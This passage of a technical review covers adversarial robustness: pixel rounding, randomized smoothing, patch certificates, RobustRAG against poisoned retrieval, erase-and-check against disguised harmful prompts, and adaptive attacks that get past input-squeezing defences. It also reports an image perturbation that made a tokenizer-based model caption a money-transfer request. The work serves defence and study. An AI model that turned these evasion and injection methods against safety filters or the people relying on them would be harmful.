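| GTSRB | Adversarial | 8 | 8 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 1 | 8 | 27.5 | 30.8 | – |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 12.9 | – |

Rounding helped most on MNIST. Reducing the images to black and white raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from zero to about 75%, with an attack budget of nearly a third of the brightness range. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format, the gain was half as large at a third of that budget, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2% to 77.2% before retraining. On the colour datasets, ordinary networks still misclassified most attacked images.

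Adversarially trained networks gained almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and lost accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. On ImageNet, their accuracy more than doubled but stayed below 13%. The result for an ordinary network on ImageNet is probably too high, because that attack took only one step while the others took between 10 and 100.

Two of the CIFAR-10 scores under attack are similar but not directly comparable, because the attack budgets differed. An ordinary network retrained on two-level pictures scored 46.4%, about the same as the adversarially trained network with eight levels, which faced a budget four times as large. The adversarially trained network also had higher clean accuracy, at 86.5% compared with 80.4%.

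Evenly spaced levels don't reflect how colours are distributed in real pictures, so Chen and colleagues also built codebooks, which are lists of permitted colours fitted to the training pictures. One procedure repeatedly picks the most common remaining colour and discards all others within a set distance of it. The other, k-medoids, searches for a list that gives a small total distance between pixels and their nearest permitted colours. The classifier then receives each pixel as the nearest colour in the codebook.

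Fitting helped most on Fashion-MNIST, where two shades chosen by k-medoids raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 38.1% to 48.4%. It didn't help on CIFAR-10. A network retrained on 512 colours (eight levels in each of three colour channels) scored 92.3% on clean pictures and 28.1% under attack. A network retrained on a fitted list of 500 colours scored 93.5% on clean pictures and 19.8% under attack.

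### When rounding provably works

To explain why MNIST was different, Chen and colleagues analysed idealized images. Each pixel starts as one of a few true colours, all at least Γ apart, and noise then shifts it by at most Γ/8. The designer doesn't know the true colours, but the procedure based on common colours finds codewords within a small distance ν of them if there is enough training data and Γ is more than 16ν.

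An attack with a budget of 5ν then can't change any pixel's codeword. Since ν is less than Γ/16, the attack moves a pixel less than 5Γ/16. Noise moves the pixel at most 2Γ/16 from its true colour, and its codeword is less than Γ/16 from that colour. These distances add up to less than Γ/2, so the pixel stays less than Γ/2 from its own codeword and, by the same sum, more than Γ/2 from every other codeword.

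Chen and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain. If a network tolerates codewords misplaced by ν, adding rounding in front of it lets it withstand attacks of up to 5ν. The guarantee requires that the colours form well-separated clusters and that the network already classifies pictures correctly when their colours are slightly off.

MNIST comes close to meeting the first condition, because nearly all its pixels are almost black or almost white. CIFAR-10 doesn't, because its training pictures contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues saw no clear clusters when they plotted samples of them.

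### Checking every picture an attacker can produce

The idealized model inspired a certificate for individual pictures. For a pixel p whose nearest codeword is c*, the attacker can reach at most the codewords c that satisfy

‖p − c‖ < ‖p − c*‖ + 2ε

The attack can move a pixel at most ε further from c*, its nearest codeword, and at most ε closer to another, so any codeword that starts at least 2ε further away than c* can't become the nearest. Taking every combination of the remaining codewords across all pixels gives a list that includes every picture the network can receive under attack. If the network labels every picture on the list correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed.

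Chen and colleagues computed this for 10,000 MNIST test pictures with two codewords. They gave up on a picture if its list exceeded a limit, which ranged from about 30 million entries at the largest budgets to a billion at the smallest. Budgets are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Budget | Certified | List too long to check | Wrong answer on the list |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 0.43% | 2.14% |
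| 0.10 | 96.43% | 1.30% | 2.27% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 29.18% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 74.38% | 0.66% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 89.48% | 0.15% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 95.67% | 0.02% |

This is a strong result at a budget of 0.1. The best earlier certified figure the paper cites, from a much more elaborate method, was 94.18%. The network mislabels 1.9% of the pictures even without an attack, and these account for most of the wrong answers.

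At a budget of 0.3, the certificate covers hardly anything, although an adversarially trained network with the same rounding scored 97.2% under the attack tested. The true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between the two. Nearly all of the gap consists of pictures that nobody could check, rather than known failures. Digits have grey edges, and a larger budget lets an attacker push more of these edge pixels across the boundary between black and white. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker could change 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical MNIST picture, which gives about 140 trillion combinations to check.

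For CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords, they counted the combinations instead of computing a certificate. The median was 300²⁷⁶, or roughly 10⁶⁸⁴. This count doesn't prove that an attack exists, since the network might label all of those pictures correctly. But ordinary networks are so sensitive to small changes that at least one wrong label is very likely, and the attacks did find wrong labels for most pictures.

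### Why codewords can't be both far apart and faithful

The codewords in a good codebook must be far enough apart that an attacker can't turn one into another, but they must also keep enough detail for a classifier to tell the classes apart. Chen and colleagues show how these demands conflict using single-pixel images. They divide the brightness range into m equal stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are far fewer than m codewords, each one covers stripes of both classes, so no classifier can be accurate. Using about m codewords puts them so close together that a small change in brightness is enough to change the class.

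Better training doesn't remove the conflict. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to 50 colours, it withstood attacks on nearly all the training pictures but on no more than half of the test pictures. They suggest that training corrects the labels of the cells around the training pictures, but that the cells around new pictures are often different. Their argument extends to rounding patches of pixels instead of single pixels, and to more elaborate encodings of the rounded values.

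### Learned codes and image tokens

Many current systems round features instead of pixels. A discrete image tokenizer is a neural network that turns a picture into a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed set of codes, so that a language model can process it much like text. The network computes a list of numbers for each token, then replaces that list with the nearest code. Many pictures produce the same tokens, so this is a form of coarsening, and it might seem to offer the protection that pixel rounding lacks.

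Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that discrete tokenizers gave almost no protection. A classifier built on the UniTok tokenizer labelled 99.2% of clean pictures correctly on an easy ten-class test, but it labelled none correctly under attack with a budget of 2 on the 255-point scale. With a budget of 4, they altered a photograph so that a language model using UniTok captioned it with a request to transfer money to a numbered account. Attacks on another tokenizer, TiTok, with the same budget changed about 125 of a picture's 128 tokens even when they failed to change its label.

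The cells offer so little protection because the network, which acts before the rounding, can turn a tiny change in the picture into a change in the features large enough to move them into other cells. If L is the most by which the network can multiply the size of a change, the certificate for codewords still works, but with Lε in place of ε. Lin and colleagues note that L is at most the product of the limits for the individual layers, and that this product can grow exponentially with depth. When it does, a code would need an enormous margin to be provably safe.

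Lin and colleagues tried to keep this factor small during training. Under an attack with a budget of 8, a network that rounded its internal signals to two levels scored 51.3%, slightly above the 49.1% of a full-precision network trained the same way. Both figures come from a one-step attack, so they may be far too high. Still, the result fits the idea that rounding features helps only if the network doesn't first magnify the attacker's change.

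Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reduced the stretching by adversarially training only the part of the tokenizer that comes before the rounding. On the same test, UniTok's accuracy under attack rose from zero to 92.1% at a budget of 2 and 75.0% at a budget of 4, with no loss on clean pictures. The codes stayed the same, so the gain came from the training. This gain was measured in tests and has no certificate to guarantee it. For one retrained version of TiTok, the attack on the tokenizer alone changed no tokens on average at a budget of 4. At the same budget, a stronger attack on the whole system cut accuracy from 89.6% to 48.8%, so it must have changed tokens.

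Results in other fields are mixed. In *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026) report that learned codes made classifiers of radio signals significantly more accurate under two gradient attacks that used full knowledge of the model. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) added a codebook to four chest X-ray models and trained it only on clean images. Noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and two attacks that could only query the model degraded the performance of all four. But their design adds the unrounded features back after the codebook step, so small changes can bypass the rounding and the combined step no longer merges observations.

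*QCLR* (2026), a method for recognising human actions from the positions of body joints, still uses plain rounding, taking each input value to the nearest 0.1. By the margin condition, this guarantees nothing for a value within ε of a rounding boundary, and a recording of many joints over many frames will usually contain some. Rounding also interrupts the gradient, which the paper presents as a benefit, but this only makes a harmful input harder to find.

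One way to soften the boundaries is to add random noise to each pixel before rounding it, as *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) describes. A value near a boundary may then round either way, so a small change to the pixel slightly changes the probability of each rounded value instead of moving the pixel by a full bin every time.

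## Getting a guarantee from random noise and partial views

An agent can weaken an attack by adding random noise to a sensor reading before rounding it. Without noise, an attacker who raises a reading from 3.48 to 3.58 makes it round to 4 instead of 3. If the agent first adds noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.5, the chance that it receives 4 or more is 48% without the attack and 56% with it, and a shift of eight percentage points is too small to overturn a clear majority.

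### A majority vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this idea into a certificate for image classifiers. Randomized smoothing wraps an existing classifier f in the following procedure:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh Gaussian noise to every value in each copy.
2. Run f on every copy and count the labels.
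3. Return the most common label, or abstain if its lead could be down to chance.
4. To certify the answer, use the counts to calculate a lower bound, p_A, on the probability of the most common label, and an upper bound, p_B, on the probability of any other label.

No change to the picture smaller than R can then alter the majority label, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve's area that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If the top label has probability 0.9, the runner-up has 0.1 and σ is 0.25, then R = (0.25/2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

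R is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. On the 255-point scale, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of 82 points to a single value, or about 1.5 points to each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture.

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the votes. We know only that 90% of the noisy copies fall in the region f labels "cat". An attacker who moves the picture by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the cloud loses the most "cat" votes if the region has a flat edge at right angles to the move. In that case, the share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r is 0.32. They also prove that the votes alone can't justify a larger radius.

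This argument does not depend on how f works. The certificate for codewords required checking every picture the attacker could produce, but this one needs only a sample of votes, so it applies to networks of any size. Sampling introduces a small chance of error, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1%.

They tested the method on ImageNet. The last column of the table converts each radius into an equal change to every value in a 224 × 224 pixel picture.

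| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Equal change to every value, in points out of 255 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 |

Certifying 49% of ImageNet pictures at any radius was a major advance, since no other certified defence had worked on pictures of that size. But the usual attacker may change every value by up to 8 points, and even the largest radius in the table covers only a quarter of that. For a fixed radius, the change allowed to each value shrinks as the square root of the number of values grows. This shrinkage is far milder than with fixed rounding, where the share of safe observations falls exponentially. Larger pictures can also tolerate more noise before they become unrecognisable, which partly makes up for the loss.

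More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy pictures to reduce this problem, but accuracy without an attack still fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

Certification is also slow. Each ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, because certifying a large radius requires near certainty about the vote. Even if every copy receives the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies. Answering without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie, even inside the certified radius. That matters for an agent if stopping is dangerous, as it might be for a car on a motorway.

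### Why rounding after the noise keeps the guarantee

In the sensor example, the noisy readings centred on 3.48 and 3.58 overlap so much that no event's probability differs by more than eight percentage points between them. Rounding the noisy reading can't widen that gap, because every event defined on the rounded value is also an event defined on the noisy reading. More generally, passing two random signals through the same procedure never makes them easier to tell apart. This rule is called the data-processing inequality, and it is closely related to Blackwell's theorem. Processing a signal can't help an ideal decision-maker, and for the same reason it can't help an attacker exceed the limit that the noise puts on their influence.

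The agent should add the noise before rounding. If it rounds first, the same noise has to hide a shift of 1 instead of 0.1, and the largest possible gap in probability rises from 8 to 68 percentage points. The agent must also draw the noise after the attacker has acted, since an attacker who knew the draw could choose a reading that exploits it.

In *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, Zhang and Liang (2019) add Gaussian noise to each pixel and then replace the pixel with the nearest colour from a short list. They draw the list from the picture itself, which gives the attacker some influence over the colours, so they also add noise to the sampled pixels before choosing among them.

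Zhang and Liang measure how distinguishable the clean and attacked pictures are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For noise alone, with d values that the attacker can each change by ε, it is at most

dε² / (2σ²)

The label is safe if the divergence is less than half the square of the vote margin, which is the top label's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, a budget of 0.1 and noise of 0.15, the formula gives a divergence of 174. Even with a unanimous vote, the divergence would have to be less than 0.5, so noise alone provides no guarantee at that budget.

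Adding the rounding step lowers the divergence. A pixel close to one of the listed colours almost always rounds to that colour, with or without the attack, so it adds almost nothing to the total. On ImageNet, rounding cut the bound to about a third. The bound was still too high to certify anything beyond a budget of 0.1 on the 255-point scale, a tenth of one step of brightness, because it sums contributions from every pixel.

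On MNIST, Zhang and Liang obtained useful certificates by coarsening the picture before adding noise, keeping only the brightest pixel in each small area. This never enlarges the attacker's change to any value, and it leaves fewer values to add up. The certified accuracy was then higher than the undefended network's accuracy under an actual attack. Shrinking the pictures improved the certificates but lowered the defended network's accuracy in tests.

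Zhang and Liang attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using a smooth substitute for the rounding function and averaging the gradient over 100 draws of noise at each step. The table shows what each ingredient contributes, measured by the percentage of pictures that the network still labelled correctly.

| Processing before classification | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
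| Rounding to four levels per colour | 20.4 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Noise | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Noise, then rounding to five colours | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |

Fixed rounding alone barely improved accuracy under attack. Noise alone improved it a great deal at the smallest attack budget, and adding rounding gave no further benefit there. At a budget of 4, however, noise and rounding together gave more than twice the accuracy of noise alone. These results cover only one kind of attack, at budgets 10 to 40 times larger than any the proof covers. In a separate test with less noise and ten colours, the combination lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 97.1% to 88.6%.

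The data-processing inequality holds for any procedure applied after the noise, including one that tries to remove it. Many recent systems use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, and then run an ordinary classifier on the result. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that such denoisers misestimate the noise, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to handle these errors produced the highest certified accuracies yet for straight-line budgets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

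Better denoising has not removed the trade-off between accuracy and guaranteed robustness. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) started from a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet and used noise levels from 1 to 2. Voting over five denoised versions of each noisy picture, rather than using just one, raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

### Counting the votes a patch can reach

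Gaussian noise is suited to defending against an attacker who makes small changes across the whole picture. A sticker on a road sign changes only a few pixels, but it changes them completely, so the altered picture is a large straight-line distance from the original. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) handles this kind of attack by replacing noise with partial views. The classifier predicts a label from one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, with everything else blanked out, and the label predicted most often is the final one.

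Each strip coarsens the picture drastically, because all pictures that agree within the strip look the same. An attacker can influence a strip's vote only by changing pixels inside it. If a strip is s pixels wide and a square patch is m pixels wide, the patch can touch at most m + s − 1 of the possible strips. At worst, each of these switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The leading label is therefore safe if its lead is greater than 2(m + s − 1), or equal to it if that label would win a tie.

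A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and has 32 possible strips, since those at the right edge wrap around to the left. If the strips are four pixels wide, a 5 × 5 pixel patch can touch eight of them, so the winning answer needs a lead of about 16 votes to be guaranteed. Suppose 22 strips vote for "cat", four vote for "dog" and six abstain. After the worst possible attack, "cat" has 14 votes and "dog" has 12, so the answer is still "cat". If the vote had been 19 to five, the attack could have made it 11 to 13 and changed the answer to "dog".

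This proof involves no sampling, since the classifier can check all 32 strips. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures against patches of 5 × 5 pixels, with 83.8% accuracy on clean pictures. The best earlier method had certified 30.3%, with 47.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% against patches of 42 × 42 pixels, with 44.6% clean accuracy. Later work combined the method with vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a set of small tiles. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), this made the method more robust and reduced the computation it needed, without substantially reducing clean accuracy.

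The guarantee depends on the assumed size and number of patches. Two 5 × 5 patches far apart could touch 16 strips, so a label would need a lead of 32, which is possible only if all the strips agree. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes this objection for medical images, where artefacts can be irregular and scattered. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly reaches all the strips, which removes the guarantee. Levine and Feizi tested such an attack and found that their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

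*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) handles changed pixels scattered anywhere in the picture by using random selections of pixels instead of strips. On MNIST, the best version showed the classifier only 45 of the 784 pixels at a time. If an attacker changes eight pixels, about 38% of the possible selections contain at least one of them, so the top label needs more than 88% of the votes to be sure of keeping a majority. Half the test digits withstood changes to at least eight pixels, and half the ImageNet pictures withstood changes to at least 16. There are too many selections to try them all, so this certificate again relies on sampling.

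### Votes over passages of text

Counting votes suits text, where distance is a poor measure of an attack but the number of passages an attacker controls may be known. Many language-model systems look up documents before answering. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents *RobustRAG*, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

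Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the highest mountain and answers from each one separately. Eight answers name Everest and two name K2. An attacker who can replace two passages can at worst change the count to six to four, so the answer remains Everest. Counting is harder in practice, because a model may write "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or a full sentence. The combining step has to recognise these as the same answer without giving a corrupted passage another way to affect the result. Isolating the passages also makes the system less capable, since a model that sees one passage at a time can't answer a question that requires facts from two.

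*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) applies a related method, erase-and-check, to harmful requests that an attacker disguises by adding meaningless text. The method runs a safety filter on the full request and on versions with parts erased, and rejects the request if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more text than the method erases, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so the method rejects any request that the filter would have caught without the disguise.

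The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add text. If the added text can only be at the end and is at most 20 tokens long, 21 checks are enough. If up to three added tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token request, there are more than 166,000 versions to check. Each check is a chance to reject a harmless request. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject about 19% of harmless requests over 21 checks if the checks were independent. The shortened versions are similar to one another, so the real figure would probably be lower, but the paper found that accuracy on safe requests falls as the procedure erases more.

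Both methods limit how many inputs an attacker can corrupt, but not what a model may do after reading a corrupted one. Passing on only numbers or fixed choices would limit that.

### From single decisions to a whole episode

An agent makes many decisions in one episode, and certificates for single steps don't combine well. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being certified, all the steps in a 200-step episode would be certified only 13% of the time. Even one uncertified step matters, because an attacker who changes the action there may lead the agent into situations it would not otherwise have met, where the certificates for the original path don't apply.

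*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the total reward and allows individual actions to change. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's position matters little while the ball is travelling away from it.

The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The attacker has a total budget B for the episode, measured as one straight-line distance across all observations, and may save it for the moments that matter most. It might seem that Cohen and colleagues' proof would apply if we treated the episode as one long observation. But the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use this to choose later changes, so the attack no longer amounts to a fixed shift of a bell curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptability doesn't worsen the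 bound. If the agent reaches some goal with probability p when only the noise is present, it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The worst case is equivalent to an attacker using the whole budget on one number in the first observation. The table applies the formula to three agents. The first succeeded in all 10,000 noisy trial episodes, which establishes with 95% confidence that p is at least 99.97%.

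| Success rate with noise but no attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.97% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 92.4% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 87.4% | 74.1% | 36.1% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 63.4% | 43.7% | 12.3% | 1.5% |

Agents that cope almost perfectly with noise keep a useful guarantee up to about twice the noise level, but those that fail one time in five lose it quickly. For tasks with a range of scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the chance of exceeding each possible score. This gives a lower bound on the average score, though any single episode may still go badly.

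The researchers tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving a car up a hill, crossing a road in Freeway, and playing one round of Pong. They used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. On Cartpole and Pong, smoothed agents were guaranteed more reward under any attack than undefended agents got under an actual one. When the researchers attacked the smoothed agents, the agents did much better than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the guarantees were too low or the attack was too weak.

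Unlike a smoothed classifier, the agent needs only one draw of noise per step, so the defence adds almost no running time. The repeated trials happen beforehand. A round of Pong took just under half a second to simulate, so 10,000 rounds took little more than an hour.

In Cartpole, the latest reading of four quantities describes the situation completely. Without a defence, an agent that received the last five readings was much more vulnerable to attack than one that received only the latest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that taking 20 inputs instead of four made the agent's network more complex and easier to exploit. Earlier readings can make up for information lost to rounding, but when the latest reading is complete, they may only give the attacker more to alter.

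The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one player scores 21 points. The proof allows for one early change ruining every later reward, although each round of Pong is almost a fresh start. The total budget an attacker needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds they want to affect, but the agent can't tolerate correspondingly more noise.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that the attacker has a separate budget ε at every step, which amounts to a total of ε√H over H steps. Its percentile bound applies to the distribution of rewards from noisy episodes, and for a fixed ε it weakens as episodes get longer. If ε is a tenth of σ and an episode lasts 100 steps, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack. At 400 steps, the guarantee drops to the second percentile.

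For tasks without randomness, *CROP* also offers a bound that holds for every episode, which it finds by search:

1. At each step, average the agent's estimate of each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation.
2. From the gaps between these averages, calculate how large a change the attacker would need to make the agent choose each alternative action.
3. Follow every action that is possible within the budget as a separate branch, and repeat the calculation at the next step.
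4. Take the lowest total reward on any branch.

The search deals with the broken chain by examining the situations that a changed action leads to. But the number of branches can grow exponentially, so the search is practical only if most steps allow just one action.

Wu and colleagues applied their methods to agents trained in nine different ways and found that the certified reward depended heavily on the task. On Freeway, agents could tolerate noise with σ as high as 1, and the most robust training methods kept high guarantees. On Pong, suitable noise levels were between 0.01 and 0.03, and the search certified a reward above zero only for very small attacks. Over a wide range of budgets, the reward found by the search exactly matched the reward under an actual attack, so no better guarantee was possible there. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certificates,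 so testing alone would not have shown the difference.

More recent work has raised the guaranteed rewards without changing this pattern. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to maximise the certified radius as well as the reward, and achieves up to twice the certified reward of earlier training methods. According to the paper, practical use is still hindered because certified reward drops rapidly to zero as the attacker's budget grows, and is well below what the same agent earns without noise. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) found that training agents to avoid variable rewards generally raised the certified minimum, especially for larger budgets, but that too much caution lowered it again.

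Noise can reduce performance so much that developers certify the noisy version of an agent but deploy the version without noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained groups of agents to reach their destinations without colliding. Adding noise with σ = 0.10 and taking a majority vote reduced their success rate without an attack to about 65% for every training method. The researchers therefore deployed the agents without noise and used the certificate only to check that training had made them less sensitive to small changes. The proof covers only the noisy version, so the deployed agents have no guarantee.

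## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Without a certificate, the only evidence for a coarsening defence is that attacks on it have failed, so the evidence is only as strong as those attacks. A static attack is designed for the undefended model, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. Researchers have tried both on many image classifiers that coarsen or otherwise transform their input. Most of these defences did well against static attacks but lost much or all of their apparent robustness under adaptive ones.

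### Comparing answers on raw and squeezed pictures

Feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses coarsening to detect attacks. The detector runs one classifier on the raw picture and on several "squeezed" copies, each smoothed or rounded to fewer brightness levels. For each copy, it adds up the absolute differences between the copy's label probabilities and the raw picture's, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If any score exceeds a threshold, it rejects the picture. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the raw picture, but 20% and 80% on a smoothed copy. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, above the threshold of 1.14 for CIFAR-10, so the detector rejects the picture.

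Xu and colleagues chose thresholds that would reject about 5% of harmless pictures. The detector caught 98% of successful static attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It did much worse against two older, cruder attacks on CIFAR-10, catching 21% and 55%. Xu and colleagues suspected that these got through because they change the picture more.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an earlier version of the detector against an attacker who knows about the squeezing. To beat rounding, the attacker searches for a small change that fools the classifier, checking after every step whether the rounded picture also fools it. The attacker repeats the search from many random starting points and keeps the smallest change that works. To beat the full detector, the attacker follows gradients through the raw and smoothed copies together, then checks the score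 with the rounded copy included.

The attack succeeded on every picture. The table shows the average size of the change it needed, measured as a straight-line distance, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker had to beat | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Smoothing (2 × 2 median filter) | 1.57 | 0.21 |
| Rounding (2 levels on MNIST, 8 on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.95 |
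| Detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.60 |

Smoothing hardly mattered, and on MNIST a larger 5 × 5 filter made the attack easier than no defence, lowering the necessary change to 0.61. Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, though, the combined detector was apparently easier to beat than the rounding it contains. A picture that beats the detector must get nearly the same wrong answer before and after rounding, so it will almost always beat rounding alone. The search against rounding must therefore have missed smaller changes that would have worked. Rounding multiplied the necessary change by at most about 2.8, not the 4.4 calculated from its own row. A change of 0.60 amounts to about 2.8 points on the 255-point scale for each value in the picture.

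He and colleagues found the same weakness in other combinations. Combining three independently designed detectors raised the change needed to fool the classifier on CIFAR-10 only from 0.11 to 0.18, partly because pictures that fooled one detector often fooled another. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) later tested ensembles of input transformations with adaptive attacks and concluded that the ensembles were less robust than expected.

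An attacker may not need to know about the squeezing. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks on the undefended classifier, but required the classifier to favour the wrong label by a wider margin. A confident wrong answer tends to survive squeezing, so the classifier's outputs for the raw and squeezed copies agree and the detector doesn't flag the picture. One such attack evaded the CIFAR-10 detector on 32% of pictures at the margin Xu and colleagues had used, and on all of them at the widest margin.

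Whether these results count as a defeat depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed. On CIFAR-10, a simpler attack reached 100% success with changes of about 18 points per value, just over twice the usual limit of 8. On MNIST, the most successful attacks changed some pixels by more than 80% of the full brightness range. Xu and colleagues objected to such large changes when they ran the attack by He and colleagues on their own final MNIST detector, which has a much stricter threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of pictures when it could change pixels without limit, but on only 1% when they capped each change at 30% of the brightness range. They enforced the cap by clipping the attack's changes, so an attack that searched within the cap from the start might do better. MNIST is also the collection on which rounding works best.

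### Codes and transformations that block the gradient

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, position k holds a one if the brightness exceeds k/10. A brightness of 0.66 exceeds 0.1 through 0.6, so it becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.69 gives the same row, while 0.71 gives 1111111000.

This thermometer code merges the same brightness values as rounding down to the nearest tenth, but the network can use the result differently. An ordinary network starts by multiplying each brightness by a fixed weight, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. With a thermometer code, the network has a separate weight for each position and can respond to each level in its own way. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that combining the code with adversarial training raised the best accuracy under the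 strongest known attack on CIFAR-10 from 50% to 79%. The encoding alone scored about 50%.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five ways of processing ImageNet pictures before classification:

- Cropping takes 30 random pieces of the picture, enlarges each one and averages the classifier's answers.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to eight levels.
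- JPEG compression discards fine detail, as it does in ordinary photo files.
- Total variation minimisation drops half the pixels at random, then builds the smoothest picture that roughly fits the rest.
- Quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 pixel patches, choosing similar ones from a library of a million patches of clean photographs.

Quilting resembles the codebooks that Chen and colleagues fitted to colours, but uses patches instead of single pixels. The output contains only pixels from clean photographs, but the attacker can still influence which patches the method selects.

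Guo and colleagues retrained classifiers on the transformed pictures and then attacked those classifiers. The attacker had the retrained classifier but didn't know about the transformation. Rounding and JPEG compression gave little protection even against this attacker. Cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting kept accuracy between 31% and 50% under four attacks, compared with 65% to 70% on clean pictures. An undefended classifier scored 76% on clean pictures.

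Guo and colleagues attributed the success of the two strongest methods to a combination of randomness and the lack of a usable gradient. By the same reasoning, they predicted that median filters would be weak, because an attacker can calculate gradients through them. The results for smoothing support this prediction. But blocking the gradient only hides harmful inputs from gradient-based search, and an attacker can get around that obstacle.

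### Following a gradient through a rounded pixel

Athalye and colleagues' first technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, uses the true coarsening to calculate the model's answer but replaces it with a smooth function to calculate the gradient. For rounding, the simplest replacement is a function that leaves the picture unchanged. This is reasonable because a rounded value is always close to the original, so the two rise at the same rate over a large enough range.

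Let L(v) be the loss when the network receives the value v. The true gradient of L(T(x)) with respect to x is zero inside every cell. The attacker replaces it with the slope of L at the rounded value:

∇ₓ L(T(x)) ≈ ∇ᵥ L(v), evaluated at v = T(x)

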